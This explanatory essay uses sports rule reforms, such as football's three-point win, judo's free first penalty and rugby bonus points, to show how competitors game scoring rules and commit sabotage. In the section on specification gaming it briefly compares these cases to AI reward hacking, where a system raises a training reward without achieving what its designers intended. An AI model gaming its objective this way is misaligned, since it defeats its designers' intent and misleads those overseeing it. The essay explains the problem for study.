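# What sports rule reforms reveal about designing objectives that resist gaming

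## Scoring rules as objectives, and how their effects are measured

A scoring rule turns what happens in a contest into points, rank, prizes or draft picks (turns to sign new players). Football leagues give points for wins and draws, some rugby competitions add a bonus for scoring many tries, and several North American leagues give their weakest teams the earliest picks. Sports bodies often revise these rules, usually to make contests livelier or fairer. In *When Sports Rules Go Awry*, a survey of rules with unintended consequences, Kendall and Lenten (2016) count 51 rule changes in the Australian Football League in the two decades after it formed a rules committee in 1994, against 17 in the twenty years before. Competitors adjust to each revision, and economists and operational researchers (who apply mathematics to practical decisions) can measure these adjustments because matches leave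 detailed records.

The organiser's aim, meaning what the rule-maker wants from the contest, rarely appears in the rule itself. A league may want attacking play, honest effort or balanced teams, but a referee cannot count any of these. The league therefore rewards a proxy, which is something countable that usually goes along with what it wants. Goals are a proxy for attacking play, and a low finish is a proxy for a team's need of new talent. Once rewards depend on the proxy, competitors look for every way of raising it, including ways that do nothing for the aim. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

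The same problem occurs outside sport, even among animals. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, an introduction from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing rubbish to its handler. The dolphin stored rubbish in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces, which earned it more fish.

Organisers also have several aims at once. In *Tournament design*, Devriesere, Csató and Goossens (2024) list four criteria that recur in the research: a tournament should reveal the true ranking of the competitors, treat them equally, generate excitement, and give everyone a reason to try their hardest whatever the standings. They add that fairness has no uniform definition and that attractiveness has several. Kendall and Lenten stress that administrators have to entertain, turn a profit and develop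 the sport, while an individual athlete typically wants to win. Athletes also care about records, fame and contracts, but these depend on winning. Some would like to play more attractively but think it is the administrators' job to reward attractive play. If so, competitors will do little to further an aim that the scoring rule leaves out.

What a competitor does at a given moment depends on the marginal incentive, which is the change in expected reward from doing a little more of some action, given the current state of play. Suppose a football league gives two points for a win and one for a draw, and a match is level with ten minutes left. If all-out attack would raise a team's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and its chance of losing by 12, it would bring an expected gain of 0.10 × (2 − 1) = 0.10 points and an expected loss of 0.12 × (1 − 0) = 0.12 points, so the team does better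 to defend. A team leading 3–0 at the same stage gains no points from another goal, though it may improve its goal difference. Leagues later raised the win to three points, hoping to make attacking worthwhile in level matches.

### Gaming, cheating and welcome adaptation

Gaming is raising one's score in ways that follow the written rules but defeat the organiser's aim. Kendall and Lenten describe a clear case from English cricket. On 24 May 1979 Somerset went into a one-day match against Worcestershire knowing that they would reach the quarter-finals unless they lost heavily. Their captain, Brian Rose, declared the innings closed after a single over (six legal deliveries), when Somerset had scored one run. Worcestershire needed ten balls to win, and the match lasted 18 minutes, including a ten-minute break between innings. Rose had checked with the Test and County Cricket Board beforehand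 and was within the laws, but the board still voted 17 to 1 to expel Somerset from the competition.

Cheating breaks the written rules, and an organiser can respond with inspection and punishment. In 2010, for example, Australia's National Rugby League stripped Melbourne Storm of two past titles because the club had breached the salary cap, the limit on what a team may pay its players. Punishment is harder to justify for gaming. Kendall and Lenten acknowledge the argument that the board's vote against Somerset punished a club that had broken no rule. The organiser can instead rewrite the rule, but this risks creating a new loophole.

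Adaptation is welcome when players respond as the organiser hoped. In 2009 field hockey introduced the self-pass, which lets a player who takes a free hit play on without first passing to a team-mate. *OR Analysis of Sporting Rules*, Wright's survey of research on 21 sports, reports that Tromp and Holmes found the time players took over a free hit virtually halved, which made the game much faster. The hockey players were seeking an advantage under the rules, just as Rose was. The two cases differ only in the organiser's aim, which is not always clear or fixed. Baseball pitchers sometimes throw wide on purpose, giving a batter a free walk to first base. Kendall and Lenten assume that nobody intended this when the rules were drafted, but it now seems an accepted part of the game.

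Artificial intelligence researchers call a parallel problem specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Much of the concern is with reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Researchers also call gaming this training reward reward hacking. The designers are in much the same position as a league. As CSET explains, designers using machine learning usually have to write down an objective that is only a simplified proxy for what they want, and a good proxy is harder to find as the task grows more complex.

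### Why economists use sports data

Palacios-Huerta (2025), in *The Beautiful Dataset*, argues that sport is among the best places to study how people respond to incentives because it often combines the control of a laboratory with the realism of the field. Economists usually have to infer people's goals and options, but in sport they know the objectives and the exact rules, and can observe strategies, actions and consequences. The subjects are experts playing for high stakes, and they have no reason to behave differently when a researcher is watching, a distortion known as the Hawthorne effect. Governing bodies also impose rule changes that competitors did not choose, which creates many natural experiments in which researchers can compare behaviour with and without a change.

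Before 2011, American football teams in the National Football League had an advantage worth 2.2 points a game after a week without a match. A labour agreement that year removed practice from those weeks, and Lopez and Bliss found that the advantage disappeared, which suggests that it had come from preparation rather than rest. Flepp, Gauriot and Singleton (2025), who introduce that study in *Sports, economics, and natural experiments*, are enthusiastic about the method but warn about external validity, meaning whether findings from one setting hold in another. Professional athletes' response to a points table is good evidence about incentives in that league, but not necessarily about incentives for office workers or software.

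A setting that isolates a rule's effect may still provide few observations. Palacios-Huerta ran penalty shoot-outs with professional footballers and found that the team kicking first won 60 percent of them when the teams alternated strictly, but 54 percent when the order was A-B-B-A. Football authorities then tried A-B-B-A in official competitions. Palacios-Huerta (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix for "The Beautiful Dataset"*, reports that each side won 18 of the 36 shoot-outs in these trials, and calls the outcome perfectly fair. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the team kicking first had kept a 60 percent chance of winning each shoot-out, it would still have won 18 or fewer about one time in seven.

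### Isolating the effect of a rule

A researcher who claims that a rule changed play needs an estimate of how play would have gone without it. The simplest approach is to compare the seasons before and after the change. The hockey finding comes from such a comparison. It is fairly persuasive because the effect was so large and the rule directly affected what was measured, although hockey changed some other rules at the same time. A change in goals per match is harder to attribute to a rule, because tactics, fitness and refereeing also drift from season to season, and the before-and-after difference includes the effects of that drift.

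Sometimes the location of a change in behaviour helps link it to a rule. The major cycling tours used to give riders who crashed in the last kilometre of a race the same time as the group they had been riding in. In 2005 the organisers extended this protection to the last three kilometres. Lybbert and colleagues, whose study Wright summarises, examined three tours before and after the change and found more crashes, and more serious ones, between three kilometres and one kilometre from the finish. This was the stretch that had gained protection, so a general rise in dangerous riding is a poor explanation. Wright considers this almost incontrovertible evidence that riders were causing crashes on purpose. The result is also consistent with riders taking more risks where a fall would not lose them time.

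Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group that kept the old rule. The researcher works out the change in each competition and subtracts one from the other:

effect = (new-rule league after − before) − (unchanged competition after − before)

Suppose goals per match rise from 2.5 to 2.8 in a league with a new points system, and from 2.6 to 2.8 in a cup without one. The before-and-after estimate of the system's effect is 0.3 goals. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the cup's rise of 0.2, leaving 0.1. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, by Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, applies this design to football's larger reward for winning, using the same teams' behaviour in a competition with unchanged incentives as the control. The subtraction is valid only if goals in the two competitions would otherwise have changed by the same amount and the new rule affects only one of them. The second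 condition may not hold, because players who appear in both competitions may carry habits from the league into the cup. The subtraction would then remove part of the real effect.

Baseball provided an unusually close comparison because in 1973 the American League began to let a designated hitter bat in place of the pitcher, while the National League kept its pitchers batting. A pitcher who never bats does not have to fear that the opposing pitcher will throw at him in revenge. Kendall and Lenten cite three studies that found a higher rate of batters hit by pitches in the American League. The comparison is cleanest for seasons before 1997, when teams from the two leagues began to play each other during the regular season.

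Regression discontinuity relies on a cut-off within the rules. Competitors just either side of the cut-off should be nearly alike except in how the rule treats them, so a sudden jump in behaviour there suggests that the rule caused it. The Boston Marathon's qualifying times have cut-offs by age. In the version Palacios-Huerta describes, a woman aged 40 to 44 had to run a marathon in under 3 hours 45 minutes to qualify, and a woman aged 45 to 49 in under 3 hours 55. Runners of 44 and 45 differ little in fitness, but the older one has ten extra minutes. Burdina, Hiller and Metz used these age cut-offs in a closely related design. They compared runners entering a new age group with runners whose standard had not changed, and found that the first group ran better, but only at younger ages.

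The method is unreliable when competitors can influence which side of the cutoff they land on. Nobody can choose their age, but runners have some control over their finishing times. In Allen and colleagues' data, which count times to the minute, 50 percent more people finished a marathon in 2:59 than in 3:00. Runners who just beat three hours probably differ in determination or pacing from those who just missed, and that could explain any later difference between the two groups.

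### What the record of rule changes can support

Governing bodies usually change several rules at once, which makes it hard for researchers to measure the effect of any one change. Wright concludes that some rugby reforms included so many changes that nobody could detect a separate effect for each. Beach volleyball began to award a point for every rally, raised the number of points needed to win a set, and changed the dimensions of the court at the same time. Ronglan and Grydeland later found an unexpected rise in the proportion of defensive plays, but their comparison cannot separate the effect of the scoring changes from that of the new court dimensions.

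Researchers, like leagues, cannot observe entertainment directly, so they also use proxies. Butler and Butler, in *Incentives and Unintended Consequences*, measure attacking play in football by the number of goals scored. The choice of proxy can determine whether a reform appears to have worked. In the early 1980s the League of Ireland awarded more points for away wins and draws, hoping that visiting teams would attack. Flepp and colleagues report that Dargahi and Reilly found no decrease in draws and no increase in away wins, but that home teams scored more goals. A researcher who counted only home goals would therefore have called the experiment a success, although it failed when judged by the behaviour of away teams.

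Kendall and Lenten's survey also gives no failure rate for rule changes, because successful ones were never candidates for inclusion. In a University of Nottingham blog post, Cass (2016) quotes Kendall as saying that the pair "compiled cases of ill-conceived rules". The survey covers more than a dozen sports and relies on news reports and match videos, since many of the incidents had never reached the scientific literature. Its cases are good evidence that a particular failure can happen, and often of the exact steps by which it happened. Kendall and Lenten acknowledge that a rule change with an unforeseen consequence may have its desired effect "the vast majority of the time".

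The usual source for how often rule changes miss their goals is Arias, Argudo and Alonso (2011). *Review of rule modification in sport* covers 47 empirical studies published between 1989 and January 2009. Butler and Butler cite it for the claim that more than a third of the rule changes considered missed their goal, but that is true only of the studies that reported an outcome. Of 35 studies of changes already in force, 7 reported that the change had met its goal, 5 reported that it had not, and 23 did not report either way. In another 10 studies, the researchers tested a modification of their own; 6 met the goal and 4 did not. Across both groups, the goal was missed in 9 of the 22 studies that reported an outcome, or 41 percent. For the changes already in force, the share of studies with a missed goal could be anywhere from 14 percent, if all the unreported outcomes were successes, to 80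 percent, if they were all failures.

The count shows that failures turn up even in a sample that nobody assembled to find them, and that researchers often study a rule change without checking whether it achieved its purpose. It is much weaker evidence about points and prizes. It counts studies rather than rule changes, and many of the studies concern children's equipment, playing surfaces or injuries. Arias and colleagues class scoring systems as rules of "external logic", which are less essential to the play itself. Seven of the 47 studies dealt only with such rules, and none of them reported whether the change had achieved its goal.

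## Larger rewards for winning, and the sabotage they can buy

In 1981 the English Football League raised the reward for a win from two points to three, while a draw still earned one. Crowds had shrunk by almost half since the 1950s, and the league hoped that more adventurous football would win them back. *Does the Three-Point Rule Make Soccer More Exciting?* (Lee and Parinduri, 2013) reports that FIFA adopted the rule for the 1994 World Cup in the United States because it feared that draws would not appeal to American audiences. Most other European leagues adopted it in the 1990s. The rule gave teams more reason to attack when the scores were level, but also gave a team in the lead more to protect.

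### The arithmetic of the third point

Consider a team that is level near the end of a match, and suppose that sitting back would secure the draw and its one point. Opening up the game gives the team a chance p of winning and a chance q of losing; otherwise the match stays level. If a win brings w points, the expected return from opening up is

w × p + 1 × (1 − p − q) = 1 + (w − 1)p − q

The team should attack when (w − 1)p is greater than q. With two points for a win, p must exceed q, so the team should attack only if that makes it more likely to win than to lose. With three points, only 2p must exceed q.

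Suppose that if the team attacks, its chance of winning (p) is 0.15 and its chance of losing (q) is 0.20, which leaves a 0.65 chance of a draw. Under the old rule, attacking earns an expected 2 × 0.15 + 0.65 = 0.95 points, less than the one point from holding the draw. Under the new rule, it earns an expected 3 × 0.15 + 0.65 = 1.10 points, so the team should attack even though its chances of winning and losing are the same.

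The inequality also helps to explain why the League of Ireland's extra points for visiting teams oddly led only the home teams to score more. Visitors received four points for a win and two for a draw, so a visiting team that was level could gain two points or lose two. The stakes were higher than under the old rule, but the ratio was still even. Home teams received three points for a win and one for a draw, so a home team that was level could gain two points but lose only one. Dargahi and Reilly (2024), in *Assessing an experimental rule change in the pay-offs for soccer league match*, explain the result by this asymmetry together with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Loss aversion would weaken the ordinary three-point rule too. A team that minds losing a point more than twice as much as it values gaining one will still sit back when its chances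 of winning and losing are equal.

The calculation is different for a team leading by one goal, which has w points and would drop to one if it conceded an equaliser. It would therefore lose one point under the old rule and two under the new, as Csató and Winkelmann (2026) point out in *Encouraging offensive play*. A second goal would make the lead safer but earn no extra points, whereas rugby's bonus for tries can give a leading team a reason to keep scoring.

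Suppose the leading team can lower the chance of an equaliser by 10 percentage points if it wastes time, fouls or replaces a forward with a defender. This gains it 0.1 points on average when a win is worth two points, and 0.2 when a win is worth three. If the likely cards, suspensions and missed chances do harm equivalent to losing 0.15 points, the tactic is worthwhile only under the three-point rule. A suspension may also do more harm when later matches carry more points, which would offset some of the change. The trailing team still gains only one point by equalising, although it has more to gain if it goes on to win.

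Three points for a win should therefore make level matches more open near the end and make teams with narrow leads more cautious. The number of goals could rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger.

### Lazear's model of sabotage

Bringing on another defender is a legitimate way to protect a lead. Pulling an opponent's shirt is sabotage, which is effort spent on lowering a rival's output instead of raising one's own. The economist Edward Lazear analysed sabotage in 1989 in a paper about pay and rivalry among workers. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, give a general version of the model, in which a contestant tries to maximise

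expected payoff = L + P(e, s) × D − C(e, s)

Here L is the loser's prize, D is the extra prize for winning, e is the contestant's productive effort and s is the contestant's sabotage. P is the chance of winning, which also depends on what the rivals do, and C is the cost of both activities. A contestant gains from adding effort as long as the resulting rise in P, multiplied by D, exceeds the extra cost, and the same is true of sabotage. Because D multiplies the return on both, an organiser who raises it to encourage effort also encourages sabotage.

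This result holds only if rewards depend on relative performance, as they do in a promotion contest. Some methods of training AI systems also reward a system for outscoring others. If each worker's pay depends only on their own output, they gain nothing by damaging a colleague's work. Contestants must also be able to damage a rival's performance, and the better chance of winning must outweigh the effort and any punishment. An organiser can therefore discourage sabotage by narrowing the prize gap, making sabotage harder or punishing it more severely.

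Some evidence from workplaces supports the model. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a Microsoft engineer who reported that colleagues openly sabotaged one another under a system that ranked employees against their peers. They also cite a survey by Drago and Garvey, who found that Australian employees helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. Direct evidence is scarce because saboteurs usually hide what they do.

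Football referees record a good deal of sabotage as fouls. Rewards are relative, since one team's win is the other's defeat, and a foul can stop an attack that might have produced a goal. Fouls break the rules, so they are not gaming in the strict sense. But the rules also set a penalty for each foul, and a team can decide that the foul is worth the penalty.

### Fouls and red cards in Spain

Spain's top division began awarding three points for a win in 1995. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared 1994/95, the last season under the old rule, with 1998/99, using the same teams' play in another tournament as a control. Teams attacked more after the reform, taking more shots and winning more corners. They also committed more fouls and received more yellow cards (formal cautions) for unsporting behaviour, as Palacios-Huerta explains in *Sports (and) Economics*, edited by García (2019). The number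 of goals did not change.

When teams were ahead, their play closely fit the arithmetic. They fielded more defenders, scored fewer further goals and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta also found that teams that engaged in more sabotage drew smaller crowds at away games, and that the reform reduced attendance overall. By that measure, the reform worked against the English league's purpose in introducing it.

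Fouls are an imperfect measure of sabotage. A team that faces more attacks has to make more tackles, and some will be fouls even if its players are no more willing to break the rules than before. This is a less convincing explanation for fouls by leading teams, whose opponents had fewer attempts on goal after the reform.

In *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010) looked instead at red cards, which remove a player for the rest of the match. A red card puts a team at a serious disadvantage, so players should risk more of them only if the actions that lead to them have become more valuable. Del Corral and colleagues used the minute of every goal and sending-off in the official match reports to work out whether a team was winning, level or losing when it lost a player.

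| State of the match for the offending team | Red cards per match, 1994/95 (two points for a win) | Red cards per match, 1995/96 (three points for a win) |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| All | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Red cards for winning teams nearly doubled, while those for losing teams fell. The pattern remained when del Corral and colleagues controlled for the teams, the referee, local rivalries and the timing of each incident. Red cards in the second season were also less common when the lead was larger, as one would expect if teams were protecting leads that a single goal could erase. The rise in total red cards is much weaker evidence, because the difference between the two seasons was not significant after similar adjustments. The reform seems to have affected which teams received red cards more than the total number.

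The table is based on fairly few red cards. Spain's top division had 20 teams in the first season and 22 in the second, so winning teams received roughly 27 red cards in 380 matches and 60 in 462. Del Corral and colleagues report very precise estimates, but they calculated this precision by treating each season as one group of related observations, a method that needs many groups to be reliable. They had only two. The shift towards winning teams is large enough to take seriously, but it is probably less certain than the published significance levels imply.

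The two research teams disagree about which seasons to compare. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta chose 1998/99 to give clubs time to adapt. Del Corral and colleagues argue that rivals quickly copy a successful tactic, and that adjacent seasons have the advantage of involving mostly the same players and clubs. They also point out that in 1998 FIFA made a tackle from behind punishable by a red card, so a comparison with 1998/99 could confuse the effect of the points with that of the new tackling rule. Another problem with the longer interval is that the European Court of Justice's 1995 Bosman ruling lifted restrictions on players' moves between clubs.

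These are good reasons to distrust a simple comparison of 1994/95 with 1998/99, but Garicano and Palacios-Huerta also had a control competition. The same clubs entered both tournaments with the same squads, so if referees applied the tackling rule the same way in both, subtracting the change in one from the change in the other removes the rule's effect. Del Corral and colleagues avoided the later rule change but had no second competition they could use to check for other differences between their two seasons. Both studies found more misconduct after the reform where the incentive to protect a lead had grown, which is reassuring, although they examined the same reform in the same league.

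### Goals and draws in other leagues

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions even about the same league. In *Are Three Points for a Win Really Better Than Two?*, Dilger and Geyer compared German league matches with German cup matches, which award no points. They found that after a win became worth three points, the league had fewer draws and more narrow wins, leading teams became more defensive, and both sides took fewer shots.

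Lee and Parinduri doubt that cup matches are a suitable comparison, because the shares of league and cup matches that were level had begun to diverge before the reform, and the cup share rose afterwards for reasons unrelated to league points. They instead looked for a sudden jump at the start of the 1995/96 season in 9,560 matches from the Bundesliga, Germany's top division. They found no significant change in draws, goals or goal difference. However, teams losing at half-time scored about 0.12 more goals in the second half, a rise of 15 percent. This does not fit the idea that leaders defended more successfully, but it was the only significant result among more than a dozen outcomes and could be due to chance. Goals are also a cruder measure of defensive play than shots or line-ups. The uncertainty about total goals was larger than the estimated effect, so the study cannot rule out a moderate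 increase.

The rule has a better record in Italy. Csató and Winkelmann report that Alfano and colleagues also looked for a jump at the time of the reform and concluded that the rule had worked as intended. Dargahi and Reilly describe the result as a shift towards trying to win matches rather than draw them.

In Portugal the effect depended on the teams' strength. Guedes and Machado found that underdogs defended more after the reform. Accounts of their results for favourites differ. Del Corral and colleagues report that favourites scored more goals, while Lee and Parinduri report that only the underdogs' play changed. Either way, the weaker teams did the opposite of what the rule's supporters had hoped. A large reward for winning matters little to a team with almost no chance of winning, and if the stronger side attacks more, the weaker side has more to defend against.

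England changed its rule more than a decade before most other countries, so its experience helps check whether their results reflect other events of the mid-1990s. Palacios-Huerta found that the variation in the number of goals changed, but found no change in the average. Sharma (2025), as summarised by Csató and Winkelmann, compared England with a weighted combination of other leagues built to resemble it. The study found that the reform made the league more evenly balanced but had no significant effect on goals per match.

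The broadest study, Moschini (2010), used data from 35 countries over 30 years and found more goals and fewer draws on average. But Dargahi and Reilly note that about a fifth of the leagues showed no significant effect on either outcome, and Lee and Parinduri report that goals fell significantly in Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic.

Some economists had expected mixed results. Brocas and Carrillo, in *Do the Three-Point Victory and Golden Goal Rules Make Soccer More Exciting?*, argue that the effect of the three-point rule depends on how much time remains. It gives a team that is level near the end more reason to attack, and if that team scores, its opponent has little time to reply. Conceding early does more harm, because the team loses the chance to push for a late win from a level score. Teams, especially weaker ones, may therefore begin more cautiously and attack later. In Brocas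 and Carrillo's model, the early caution outweighs the late attacking, so teams defend more on average. This result depends on the model's assumptions. Lee and Parinduri report that in another model, built by Haugen, three points led to more attacking play overall.

Dewenter and Namini (2013), in *How to Make Soccer More Attractive?*, make a similar prediction for a different reason. They assume that a home team wants to please its crowd and so attacks more than it would if it cared only about points. With a larger reward for winning, excessive attacking puts more points at risk, so the home team becomes more defensive. This holds only if the home team's bias towards attacking is strong enough and a team's best response to a more attacking opponent is to attack less. Dewenter and Namini found support in German data, using the share of seats filled as a measure of the bias. This test is indirect,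 because matches in full stadiums may also differ in other ways, such as quality or importance.

Across these studies, the best-supported benefit of three points is a small fall in draws in some leagues. There is no good reason to expect a general rise in goals. The evidence that leading teams became more defensive comes from Spain and from one of the two German comparisons. The evidence on sabotage comes mainly from Spain. It is consistent with Lazear's model but does not establish that the third point had the same effect everywhere.

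Points are also only a means to something else, such as a title or a place in the next round. In 2024 the Champions League, Europe's main club competition, replaced its groups of four with a single table of 36 teams. A win was still worth three points, but the share of drawn matches fell from an average of 23 percent over the previous 21 seasons to 15 percent over the next two. Csató and Winkelmann simulated both formats and calculated how much a win or a defeat would change each team's chance of qualifying, compared with a draw. Winning was relatively more valuable in the new format. About half of the increase came from new qualification cut-offs and half from the single table. Teams therefore had a stronger incentive to attack, but the simulation does not show that this caused the fall in draws, and two seasons are too few for a reliable statistical test.

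Football also tried rewarding a single goal more heavily. Under the golden goal rule, the first goal in extra time won the match. This made attacking more rewarding, but a team that conceded had no chance to recover, and a team confident of winning a penalty shoot-out had a reason to defend and wait for it. The rule may therefore have encouraged caution. Brocas and Carrillo's analysis suggests that the incentive to attack in extra time was stronger when the golden goal was combined with three points for a win. Football later abandoned the golden goal.

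### Making sabotage cheaper: judo's free penalty

An organiser can also change the amount of sabotage by changing how it is punished. Del Corral and colleagues suggest replacing some red cards with a penalty kick or a temporary exclusion, although a new penalty can shift misconduct to other offences. Judo provides a test of weaker punishment, because in 2009 it began letting competitors receive one minor penalty without consequence.

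Judo referees penalise small infringements, such as bending back an opponent's fingers, stepping out of the contest area or fighting too defensively, with a shido. Until the end of 2008, a fighter's first shido gave the opponent a koka, the lowest of four scores. A second raised this to the next score up, a third to the one above that, and a fourth lost the fight. On 1 January 2009 the International Judo Federation abolished the koka. The first shido then became a warning with no effect on the score, while later ones gave the opponent the same scores as before.

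*Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Natural Experiment* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) compared all 1,422 fights at the 2007 and 2009 judo world championships. The share of fighters who finished without a shido penalty fell from 66.3 percent to 42.3 percent, and the average number of shidos per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99. Many fights end early with a knockout score, leaving little time to offend. When those fights are excluded, the share with no shido fell from 49.6 percent to 23.3 percent.

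The share of fighters with two or more shidos tripled, from 10 percent to 30.3 percent, although the punishment for shidos after the first had not changed. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters now used the first shido as soon as they were in difficulty, which left them more time to collect others. The first one did come earlier, after an average of 107 seconds instead of 139. If this explanation is right, removing the punishment for a first offence also led to more of the offences that were still punished.

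The comparison covers only one championship before the change and one after, so the difference might reflect a trend in the sport or something particular to one event. Balafoutas and colleagues therefore collected averages for earlier championships, back to 1995. Between 2003 and 2007, penalties fell and the first one came later in a fight, so the rise in 2009 reversed the recent trend. This makes a gradual change in fighting style an unlikely explanation. Other differences between the two events could still explain the rise, and no comparable competition kept the old rule.

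The rise in penalties is too large and abrupt to dismiss, but sabotage may explain only part of it. The federation also abolished the koka, the score for the weakest successful throws, which reduced the reward for attacking on the same day that the first shido stopped affecting the score. Referees may also have become stricter, since it is easier to penalise a fighter when the penalty does not change the score.

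Fighters were more likely to receive penalties when they faced a highly ranked opponent, and slightly less likely when they were highly ranked themselves. The opponent's ranking mattered considerably more. Balafoutas and colleagues conclude that weaker competitors tend to sabotage stronger ones, which agrees with Chowdhury and Gürtler's finding that most sabotage targets the most able contestant. The 2009 change did not significantly alter this pattern. Some of these penalties were probably unplanned, because a fighter overwhelmed by a better opponent is likely to look too defensive.

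The share of fights decided by a shido rose from 10.6 percent to 17.3 percent. Wins through attacking scores, excluding the abolished koka, fell from 79.6 percent to 75.1 percent. At a tournament in Amsterdam in 2011, Balafoutas and colleagues asked spectators to rate their agreement with statements about the sport on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement averaged 4.55 for being happy when a knockout score decides a fight, and 1.47 for wanting to see as many shido as possible.

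## Bonuses that stop paying at a threshold

The three-point rule raised the reward for winning. Organisers can also reward part of the play itself. Many rugby union competitions give a league point to any team that scores four tries in a match. (A team scores a try, worth five points on the scoreboard, by grounding the ball beyond the opponent's goal line.) The league point is a threshold bonus, which a competitor receives in full on reaching a fixed level, with nothing more for going beyond it. Sumo has something similar. A wrestler's eighth win in a 15-bout tournament matters much more than the seventh or ninth.

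The bonus affects a team's decisions only as far as another try would change its chance of reaching the line:

marginal incentive = bonus × (chance of reaching the line with another try now − chance without it)

Suppose a team is attacking late in a match and expects two more attacks after this one, each with a one in five chance of a try. The table compares the bonus with a proportional reward of a quarter of a point per try. Both give one league point for four tries.

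| Tries already scored | Value of a try now, with one point for reaching four | Value of a try now, with a quarter of a point per try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0.25 |

The threshold bonus gives a team with three tries a much stronger incentive to score again than the proportional reward does. It gives a team with one try almost no incentive, and a team with four none. An organiser who wants a burst of effort at one point might prefer the threshold, but one who wants steady attacking would not.

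A team cannot lose a four-try bonus once it has scored its fourth try, but if the bonus requires scoring three more tries than the opponent, a team three tries ahead can still lose it by conceding a try.

### Rugby's two bonus points

New Zealand's provincial championship introduced a bonus for narrow defeats in 1986, and other competitions gradually followed. The European Rugby Cup, the continent's main club competition, adopted two bonuses in 2003. Its chief executive said they would "encourage and reward positive, attacking play", according to Munster Rugby's *Heineken Cup Bonus Points System* (2003).

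Under the new rules, a team earned four points for a win and two for a draw. Any team that scored at least four tries earned a bonus point, as did any team that lost by seven points or fewer. A winner could therefore earn up to five points and a loser up to two. A win had previously earned two points and a draw one, so a win was still worth twice as much as a draw, and the new incentives came from the bonuses. The bonuses applied only in the group phase, in which each team played six matches.

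Butler and Butler illustrate the losing bonus with a team that trails 20–6 with seconds to play. The team cannot win, and under the old rules it had nothing to gain in the league table. A converted try (a try plus the kick that follows) is worth seven points. It would make the score 20–13 and, with the bonus, earn the team a league point.

The same bonus can also make a losing team cautious. Suppose the team is 20–13 down and has the ball in the final seconds. A converted try would earn a draw and two points, one more than it has now, but if its attack breaks down and the opponent scores, it loses the point it has. It should therefore attack only if it is more likely to score than to concede, whereas without the bonus it would lose nothing by attacking.

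A single bonus can decide a season. The Whanganui Chronicle reports that a converted try earned the New Zealand provincial team Wanganui two bonus points in a defeat, one for its fourth try and one for the narrow margin. That left Wanganui level with Thames Valley, and it reached the Lochore Cup play-offs on a points difference better by five. It then won the final 14–12.

Such cases are rare, at least in England's Premiership. Ellie Nesbitt of Nottingham Trent University found that bonus points made a major difference to only 2.28 percent of team positions over 24 seasons (The Irish Times, *Why bonus points may not be all that useful in deciding rugby competitions*, 2025). The bonuses could still have affected play, since the order of the teams might barely change if they led every team to score more tries. But a reward that seldom alters a final position gives a coach little reason to risk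 a win for it.

### Fourth tries and fifth tries

*Bonus incentives and team effort levels* (Butler, Lenten and Massey, 2020) compares matches before and after the 2003 European change, using the 1996/97 to 2013/14 seasons. It estimates how likely teams were to score a fourth try, and then a fifth. Measured from kick-off, home teams became significantly more likely to score four tries after the bonus was introduced, but away teams did not. Among teams that already had three tries, both home and away teams became more likely to score a fourth. Neither became significantly more likely to score a fifth after scoring four.

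The results up to the fourth try are consistent with how a threshold bonus should affect teams. Away teams responded only when they were one try short, when the incentive to score another is strongest. Home teams responded from the start, probably because home advantage gave them a realistic chance of four tries in more matches.

The results for fifth tries are more disputed. Butler and Butler call the bonus a perverse incentive that has arguably made matches less entertaining, because teams ease off once they have earned it. In *If you want to know how bonus schemes can come unstuck*, an article in The Conversation written before the study was published, Lenten reported that significantly fewer teams scored five or more tries. An economics blog post, *Bonus points for tries in rugby create incentives in both directions* (2021), gives a similar account of the published study. However, according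 to the study's abstract, the bonus increased effort "without reducing production after the bonus is achieved", and Butler and Butler's summary of the results says only that fifth tries did not become significantly more likely.

A bonus that ends at four tries gives a team no additional reason to score a fifth, but the team keeps whatever reason it had before. The simplest prediction is therefore that teams with four tries play much as they did before 2003, with little rise or fall in fifth tries. Butler and colleagues' published conclusion matches this prediction, which makes the bonus a limited success rather than a perverse incentive.

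Even a real fall in fifth tries would not prove that teams were easing off. Lenten explains that many teams are already comfortably ahead late in the match when they score their fourth try. But such teams had little reason to keep attacking before the bonus existed either. The bonus may instead have changed which teams reached four tries. If it led weaker attacking teams to force a fourth try in the closing minutes, more of the teams on four tries would have had neither the time nor the ability to score again. A smaller share of teams with four tries would then score a fifth, even if none of them relaxed.

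Lenten also notes that average scores were about 15 percent lower in the seasons with bonuses, possibly for unrelated reasons. If scoring was already declining, the rise in fourth tries is more impressive, and the bonus might have had a small benefit for fifth tries even though their rate didn't change. Butler and colleagues call their evidence qualified.

Lenten and Winchester looked for the effect in the last eight minutes of matches in Super Rugby, the southern hemisphere's main club competition, where it should be strongest. According to Butler and Butler, they found that after the competition introduced a bonus point, teams were more likely to score a try in this period if it would earn them the point. As with the crashes in cycling, the change appeared where the rule had altered the incentive, so a general trend is unlikely to explain it. Kendall and Lenten report that Lenten and Winchester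 considered the change in play favourable and thought the Six Nations, Europe's main championship for national teams, could benefit from a similar system. The Six Nations introduced bonus points in 2017.

### Rewarding the margin instead

Butler and Butler propose replacing the fixed target with a moving one, such as a bonus for winning by ten points or more. A team could not be sure of this bonus until full-time, so it would have a reason to keep playing. But a team could also build its lead with penalty kicks, which are worth three points each, so the bonus would be a weaker incentive to score tries. Super Rugby had already adopted a version based on tries in 2016, when it replaced its four-try bonus with a point for scoring at least three more tries than the opponent. French competitions also used this rule.

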